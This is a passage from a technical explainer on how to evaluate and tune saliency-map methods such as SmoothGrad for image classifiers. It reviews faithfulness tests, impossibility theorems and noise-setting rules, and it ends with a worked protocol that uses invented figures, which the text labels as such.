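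Tomsett and colleagues also measured whether each test ranks the methods consistently across images, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and without the edge drawing it was 0.37. The method with the best average score may therefore produce a worse map than other methods for a particular image. The correlation between the single-pixel test and the usual deletion test ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the method. Even when the same pixels were replaced, scores using random colours correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77 with scores using the average colour. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they examined one network, and they did not test SmoothGrad.

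He and colleagues looked for tests that do not need unfamiliar images. They put a small white square in the corner of 5% of the training images and gave all of these images the same label, so the network learned to predict that label whenever the square was present. They then ran two tests with the square:

- They saved the network at intervals while it learned the square, and checked whether the top 10% of pixels in the map covered more of the square as the probability of the label rose.
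- They added the square to an image bit by bit and made the same comparison.

Another test uses no square and checks whether the maps stabilize during training as the network's error does. Each test's score is the correlation between the two trends it compares. On CIFAR-10, the average score over the three tests was 0.71 for SmoothGrad-Squared applied to integrated gradients, 0.71 for sliding a patch over the image and 0.62 for plain integrated gradients. SmoothGrad-Squared with integrated gradients also did well on most of the other data, including text and program code.

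Correlation is a lenient measure here because it depends on whether two curves rise together, not on how high they are. If a map's coverage of the square rises from 1% to 3% in step with the probability, the map gets a perfect score although it misses nearly all of the square. The tests also require a network that someone has deliberately altered or saved during training. The settings that He and colleagues varied were those of LIME, not SmoothGrad's noise level.

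Still, squared averages did well both here and in ROAR, which is some evidence in their favor because the two tests have different weaknesses. The agreement is only partial, since the method that did best in the trend tests also used integrated gradients, and signed SmoothGrad showed no benefit in ROAR.

### Why the tests disagree

Tomsett and colleagues treat low agreement as a sign that the tests are unreliable. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue instead that the tests differ mainly because they check different claims. They break each test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight existing tests this way, including infidelity and several versions of deletion and insertion.

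Suppose a network gives a photograph a high score for "horse" if it contains either a horse or the photographer's tag. For a photograph that contains both, a saliency map marks only the tag. The map passes a test that keeps the tag and removes everything else, because the score stays high. It fails a test that removes only the tag, because the horse keeps the score high. The tag is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary. A saliency map does not indicate whether the marked pixels are supposed to be sufficient or necessary, so both verdicts are correct.

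Shanklin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider three tests: infidelity, the keep-only-this test and the remove-this test. For any two of them, some model has a pair of explanations that the two tests rank in opposite orders. More careful measurement would not remove this disagreement. They conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement, that an explanation be accurate about the model, but that this requirement is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims.

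On this view, the user's purpose has to settle what the mathematics leaves open. The case study is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, giving the principal reasons. The official guidance describes one method that compares the applicant with people who only just passed, which supports using a barely successful applicant as the comparison. A purely mathematical treatment might just as well use a blank form. Saliency maps rarely come with such guidance, but a user can often supply it. For example, someone worried about sensor noise cares about small changes to many pixels, while someone worried about a watermark cares about removing one region.

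This argument is convincing for disagreements between well-specified tests, but some results come from faulty measurement, regardless of what the map is meant to show. An edge drawing did well in one test because average grey is a poor way to erase a patch of even colour, and random deletion beat most maps because the images had become strange. Accepting many standards also lets developers try several tests and report the one that favours their method. The reported success is then weaker evidence because the test was chosen for its result, as when a map is chosen by eye.

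### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some methods cannot reliably answer certain questions about a model. The theorem covers methods that are both complete (the values add up to the change in score from the baseline) and linear. A method is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each pixel, each pixel's value depends only on that pixel's own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which divides the score among the inputs by a rule from game theory.

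The user wants to settle a yes-or-no question about how the score behaves while one pixel varies within a small range, for instance whether brightening the pixel raises the score. Let the sensitivity be the user's chance of correctly answering yes, for the least favourable model where yes is right, and let the specificity be the same for no. The theorem states that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

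which a user can also achieve by tossing a coin and ignoring the map.

A one-pixel example shows why. Suppose two models both give a score of 0 when the pixel is black and 1 at its current brightness of 0.8, but near 0.8 the score rises with brightness in one model and falls in the other. Completeness requires the pixel's attribution to be $1 - 0 = 1$ in both, so the user cannot use it to tell the models apart. The proof extends this construction. Whatever the model does near the image, one can change its behavior elsewhere so that the method returns any desired value.

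The theorem assumes that the baseline gives some weight to pixel values outside the range the user is interested in, as a black baseline does for most pixels. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which is true of ReLU networks of moderate size. The theorem does not hold for linear models, where most methods give the right answer. It also concerns the worst model in the family, which need not resemble a trained network. Errors can still be common, however. Bilodeau and colleagues show that in a very simple family of curves, a complete and linear method gets the direction of the effect wrong for between a quarter and a half of the models.

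The theorem does not apply to the raw gradient, because the gradient is not complete and uses no baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly shows whether the score is sensitive to small enough changes in a pixel.

SmoothGrad is not complete either. In the two-pixel example, its entries at 10% noise add up to 0.77, while the score differs from that of a black image by only 0.20. The theorem as stated therefore does not apply to SmoothGrad, but the construction behind its proof still works whenever the noise extends beyond the range in question. Suppose the user wants to know what happens within 0.05 of a pixel's current brightness, and uses 10% noise. About 38% of the noisy copies fall inside this range and 62% outside. The SmoothGrad entry is 0.38 if the slope is 1 inside the range and 0 outside, and it is also 0.38 if the slope is −1 inside and 1.24 outside. Two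 models can therefore have the same map value even though they respond in opposite directions to the changes the user cares about. With less noise, the slope outside has to be more extreme to compensate, and in the limit of no noise the construction stops working.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested SmoothGrad only by experiment. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and computed maps for 20 test examples, using ten randomly chosen pixels per image. They varied each pixel by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether brightening it raised the score and whether the score was unusually sensitive to it. On simple tabular data, raw gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME predicted these outcomes better than integrated gradients and SHAP. On images, all five were close to random guessing. This is a poor result for image maps, but testing single pixels is demanding, because a map may locate the right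 region even when it is wrong about most of the pixels in it.

They recommend stating the question precisely and then testing the model directly by altering the input many times and recording the output. Twenty altered copies are enough to trace how a score responds to one pixel. Doing this for all 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image would take about a million evaluations, so the approach suits questions about a few pixels or a single region.

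## Setting the noise level without judging by eye

Several research groups have proposed rules for calculating the noise level without comparing maps by eye. A user who commits to such a rule in advance can no longer pick the map they expected. But none of the rules gives a uniquely correct level, because each depends on a measure, weighting or threshold that someone chose. For now, users do better to show maps at a range of noise levels and test their interpretation of the maps by changing the image.

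### Matching the noise to the classifier

On the frequency account, each noise level passes a band of frequencies to the map. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* proposes using the level whose band best matches the frequencies in the class score, as measured by the cosine similarity of the two spectra.

The user doesn't have to compute a spectrum. Under the paper's approximation for SmoothGrad-Squared, the overlap between band and classifier is proportional to $T(\sigma)$, the sum of all the entries in the SmoothGrad-Squared map. The size of the band itself is proportional to $\sigma^{-5/2}$. Dividing one by the other gives

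$$\text{similarity} \propto \sigma^{5/2}\, T(\sigma).$$

The user computes a map at each of several noise levels, adds up its pixel values, multiplies the sum by $\sigma^{5/2}$ and keeps the level with the largest result. Doubling the noise multiplies this factor by 5.7, so the result increases unless the sum drops by more than 82%.

The sum does not always drop that fast. In the earlier two-pixel example, pixel 1 has a steady slope of 0.5, while pixel 2 has a slope of 2 within 0.01 of its current brightness and is flat beyond. The sum of the squared averages is 0.88 at 5% noise, 0.57 at 10% and 0.41 at 20%. The similarity therefore keeps rising, and the rule always returns the highest noise level the user allowed. Pixel 2 ranks first if the search stops at 10%, but pixel 1 does if it stops at 20%.

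In real networks the similarity can peak earlier. For one photograph in the paper, the peak is at half of the maximum noise. This may be partly because, in this calculation, the image fades as the noise gets stronger. The maximum still matters, and setting it involves a judgement by eye. The paper sets it just before the classifier begins to behave oddly under heavy noise, because the maps look worse beyond that point.

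The user also has to decide whether to find one σ for the whole dataset, one for each image or one for each pixel. In the paper, "optimal" refers only to how much information the calculation extracts, whether or not a person would consider it relevant. Other measures have different optima. For example, the best noise level is always zero when measured by the explanation gap of Mehrpanah and colleagues.

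### Averaging over noise levels

The paper's other proposal, SpectralLens, averages SmoothGrad-Squared maps over noise levels drawn evenly between zero and the maximum, instead of choosing one level. The ranking then doesn't depend on one level alone, which is an advantage over showing a map from a single level.

Even weighting still involves a choice, though, because the result depends on whether the average is even over σ or over the variance, σ². In the paper's approximation, if two waves have the same power and frequencies of 5 and 20, the faster one gets 16 times the weight in a squared map without noise. Averaging evenly over σ from 0% to 20% reduces this to about four times, while averaging evenly over σ² gives the two waves nearly equal weight. Both are natural ways to spread the noise levels, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

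The range of noise levels can also change which pixel ranks first. In the two-pixel example above, pixel 1 has a squared average of 0.25 at every noise level. For pixel 2, the average over levels from 0% to 20% is 0.65, which ranks it above pixel 1, but over the customary range of 10% to 20% it falls to 0.22, below pixel 1.

*On Spectral Properties* compares both proposals with SmoothGrad-Squared at the usual 10% noise. The table gives the deletion scores on ImageNet for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Lower scores are better.

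| How the noise is set | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Default, 10% | 0.157 | 0.209 |
| Most similar level for each image | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| SpectralLens | 0.169 | 0.149 |

The default did best on ResNet-50 and worst on the transformer, while the calculated level did worst on ResNet-50. The methods therefore rank differently on the two networks, although the paper describes the trends as very similar. Each gap between neighbouring methods is larger than the margin given for either score. The calculated level has no consistent advantage on the test its inventors used. The scores don't show that the default maps are more faithful on ResNet-50, because deletion scores are a doubtful standard, as the last section explained.

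### Keeping the noisy pixels in range

*Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents AdaptGrad, a method based on the fact that noise pushes some pixel values outside the range an image can have. With 20% noise and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 12.6% of the noisy pixel values fell outside this range. Zhou and colleagues regard the gradients at such values as meaningless and think they cause the speckle that remains in a SmoothGrad map after many samples.

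Their solution is to give every pixel its own noise level,

$$\sigma_i = \frac{d_i}{z_c},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the range, and $z_c$ is a number that depends on a confidence level $c$. The idea is that a noisy pixel should stay in range with a probability of at least $c$. They recommend $c = 0.95$, for which their formula gives $z_c = 2.24$. (This is stricter than it needs to be, since at most 2.5% of the noisy values then fall outside the range, not 5%.) For pixels between 0 and 1, the noise levels are:

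| Brightness of the pixel | $c = 0.95$ | $c = 0.99$ | $c = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 22% | 18% | 14% |

Choosing $c$ is therefore another way of choosing the noise level, and Zhou and colleagues concede that the choice is still "empirical". But $c$ has a definite meaning, since it determines how often a noisy pixel may leave the valid range.

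A less obvious drawback is that the amount of smoothing now depends on the photograph, because dark and very bright areas get little noise and mid-grey areas get a lot. Suppose a pixel's effect on the score is the ripple from the earlier example, with a raw slope of 2. If the pixel is mid-grey, AdaptGrad's 22% noise reduces its entry to almost nothing. If the pixel has a brightness of 0.1 and the same ripple, its entry is 1.34. The network is equally sensitive to both pixels, but only the dark one shows up in the map. The map could therefore contain some of the photograph's light and shade, which is a good reason to compare it with the map of a randomized network.

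Zhou and colleagues mainly report measures of how the map looks. One is sparseness, which measures how concentrated the values are in a few pixels. On the image classifier VGG16, sparseness was 0.561 for AdaptGrad, 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.542 for the raw gradient. They acknowledge that such measures assess an explanation only indirectly. An edge drawing with thin lines on a black background would also be sparse.

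### Adding noise to the network instead

*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) perturbs the network's weights instead of the image. It multiplies every weight by a random number with a mean of 1, computes the map, repeats this with new random numbers and averages the maps. About ten repetitions were enough in the paper's experiments.

The standard deviation of these random numbers is again a noise level, and Bykov and colleagues set it by its effect on accuracy. They define the relative accuracy drop as

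$$1 - \frac{A(\sigma) - A_{\text{chance}}}{A(0) - A_{\text{chance}}},$$

where $A(\sigma)$ is the accuracy at noise level σ, and recommend noise that makes this about 5%. For a classifier with ten equally common classes and an accuracy of 90%, chance is 10%, so the accuracy above chance is 80 points. The user increases the noise until 5% of that is gone, which leaves an accuracy of 86%.

This rule can be applied without looking at a map. The 5% figure comes from a test in which Bykov and colleagues pasted MNIST digits onto unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs, so that only the digit could help the network, and checked how well the maps agreed with the digit's position. For most of the network designs they tried, the agreement improved as the noise increased until accuracy had dropped by about 5%, and then got worse.

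This is much better than judging by eye, because the right answer is roughly known for these images. Bykov and colleagues used 256 images of the same kind to compare NoiseGrad with SmoothGrad. In NoiseGrad maps, 83.5% of the top-ranked pixels lay in a box around the digit, compared with 82.6% for SmoothGrad and 73.2% for the raw gradient. NoiseGrad had a larger advantage in robustness to small changes in the image. It is less clear whether 5% is also right for ordinary photographs, and Bykov and colleagues question whether object outlines can serve as the truth when the network may be using the background.

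NoiseGrad describes the average behaviour of many networks close to the user's own, not exactly that of the user's network. This average may hide an error that depends on a precise combination of weights in one network.

SmoothGrad's noise can also be set by its effect on the model. Bykov and colleagues found that the customary 10% to 20% noise in the image reduces accuracy significantly. A user could raise σ only until accuracy drops by a stated amount or, for a single image, until the model labels a stated share of the noisy copies differently from the original. That share would be arbitrary, but readers would know what it meant.

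### Searching for the best score

Unlike the rules so far, adaptive noising sets the noise for each image by checking where the finished map puts its bright pixels. It comes from *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020). SmoothTaylor multiplies the gradient at each noisy copy by the difference between the image and the copy, then averages the results. This average measures how the blurred score curves, whereas SmoothGrad measures its slope. In a linear model, the differences cancel and the expected SmoothTaylor map is zero everywhere. The search for σ would still work with any smoothing method.

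The search starts with σ set to the image's average absolute pixel value. At each step it tries a slightly higher σ and, if that scores worse, a slightly lower one. It takes smaller steps after a failure, stops after at most 20 rounds, and returns the σ with the best score.

The user decides what to score, and Goh and colleagues tried two measures. For the deletion score, they divided the image into windows of 15 by 15 pixels, replaced the 30 windows that the map ranked highest with random values, one after another, and measured the area under the curve of the class score. For roughness, they measured how much neighbouring pixels of the map differ, at several scales. Lower is better for both. These are the averages over 1,000 ImageNet photographs for the classifier DenseNet121:

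| How the noise is set | Deletion score | Roughness |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 21.20 | 1.19 |
| Tuned to each image's deletion score | 19.55 | 1.14 |
| Tuned to each image's roughness | 22.14 | 0.99 |

In the bottom row, choosing the smoothest map made the deletion score worse than leaving the noise alone. Many users do something close to this when they choose by eye.

Goh and colleagues tuned σ on the deletion score and then reported the same score, so they are wrong to take the middle row as conclusive evidence for tuning each image separately. Choosing σ by score has the same selection problem as choosing it by eye. Keeping the best of many scores will show an improvement even if none of the maps is any better. Suppose all noise levels are equally good and an image's scores at 20 levels differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The best of the 20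 will then be about 1.7 points lower than the average, which is as large as the whole reported gain.

That figure for the standard deviation is invented, so the calculation doesn't show that the gain is spurious. There is a decent reason to expect a real gain, because smoothing a ReLU network works only if the noisy copies of an image get past the network's nearest kinks, and the distance to those kinks varies from image to image. Still, changing the fixed noise level from 0.3 to 0.7 moved the average deletion score by only 0.11 points, so the gain from tuning must come from differences between individual images, where it is hard to tell whether a noise level scored well by chance.

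The remedy is to tune the noise level on one test and report the result of another. Repeating the deletion test with fresh random values would reduce the effect of chance. Replacing the windows with a blurred version of the photograph would be better, because a map can also score well because of how the network reacts to patches of random colour. Even then, the user has only found the best map by some measure, and Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, note that it is poorly understood which aspects of an explanation lead to a high score on each measure.

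### Reporting the whole range

Even without a perfect rule, a user can avoid most of the damage from selection by choosing the settings before looking at any map of the image in question. If the settings need some experimenting, the user can do that on other images. If one map has to represent the rest, its noise level can be based on the question the user wants to answer. For example, someone worried about 5% sensor noise has a reason to use 5%.

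The maps at all the other levels belong next to that map. *On Spectral Properties* measures how much an image's maps change with σ as one minus the average cosine similarity between the map without noise and the maps with noise. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, this score had no clear relation to the classifier's uncertainty, so a confident prediction is no reason to skip the other levels.

Twenty pictures in a row are hard to take in, so the user should also report which pixels keep their rank. A simple way is to list the pixels that are in the top 5% at every noise level. A pixel that drops out as the noise increases may still matter for small changes. ArgLens, also from *On Spectral Properties*, shows where this happens by colouring each pixel according to the noise level at which its squared average is largest.

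Pixels can also keep their rank because they lie on a strong edge in the photograph, so the user needs the same maps from a copy of the network with random weights for comparison. The claim is about the network's output, so the last step is always to change the image and check how the output changes.

### A protocol for one image

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "gazelle", and the user wants to know which part of the picture the label depends on. The animal covers 20% of the photograph. All the figures in this example are invented.

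1. Before computing any map, write down the class score, the method (here SmoothGrad, with absolute values taken after averaging), the noise levels (0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%), the number of samples (200) and the colour scaling. Draw the outline of the animal now as well.
2. At each level with noise, compute the map twice with fresh random numbers, and count how many of the noisy copies the network still labels "gazelle".
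3. Compute the same maps for five copies of the network with random weights.
4. List the pixels that stay in the top 5% from 5% to 20% noise, for the trained network and for the random ones.
5. State a claim that could turn out to be false, and test it by changing the image in at least two ways.

For a 224 by 224 pixel image, this takes about 5,600 backward passes, compared with 50 for a typical SmoothGrad map. Steps 2 and 3 might give the following results, where the overlap is the share of the top 5% of pixels that both runs have in common.

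| Noise level | Copies still labelled "gazelle" | Overlap of the two runs | Top 5% on the animal, trained | Top 5% on the animal, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 34% | 22% |
| 5% | 100% | 84% | 58% | 35% |
| 10% | 97% | 82% | 66% | 41% |
| 15% | 81% | 77% | 69% | 44% |
| 20% | 52% | 68% | 71% | 46% |

From 5% noise upwards, the apparent improvement in the map comes mostly from the photograph and the architecture. The random networks' maps also move onto the animal as the noise increases, and the difference between trained and random networks stays at 23 to 25 points. Someone choosing by eye would probably prefer the map at 20% noise, which has the most highlights on the animal, but at that level the network classifies almost half of the noisy copies as something other than a gazelle.

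The top 5% consists of 2,509 pixels. Suppose 1,100 of them stay in the top 5% as the noise level rises from 5% to 20%, and 700 of these lie on the horns. In the random networks, an average of 150 such pixels lie on the horns. The user can now make the specific claim that the score depends more on the horns than on other parts of the picture.

To test it, the user replaces the horns with random colours 50 times and averages the class score, much as Goh and colleagues do with their windows. The user then does the same to a patch of the animal's flank and a patch of grass, each with the same shape and area as the horns. Finally, the user repeats the test, replacing each region with a blurred version of itself instead of random colours.

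| Area replaced | Score with random colours | Score with blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Horns | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Flank | 13.2 | 13.6 |
| Grass | 13.5 | 13.7 |

Both replacements support the claim. If only the random colours had lowered the score, the network might have been reacting to the strange colours on the animal's head, and the user would have to report that the two tests gave conflicting results. Neither test shows that the grass as a whole is unimportant, because the user replaced only a small patch of it.

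The published caption could then read: "SmoothGrad, 200 samples, absolute values after averaging, colours capped at the 99th percentile. We fixed all settings in advance and show every noise level. Of the top 5% of pixels, 44% stay in the top 5% as noise rises from 5% to 20%, and most of these are on the horns; networks with random weights do not show this concentration. Replacing the horns lowers the class score from 14.0 to between 9 and 10, while replacing equal areas of flank or grass lowers it by less than 1. We did not test the background as a whole."
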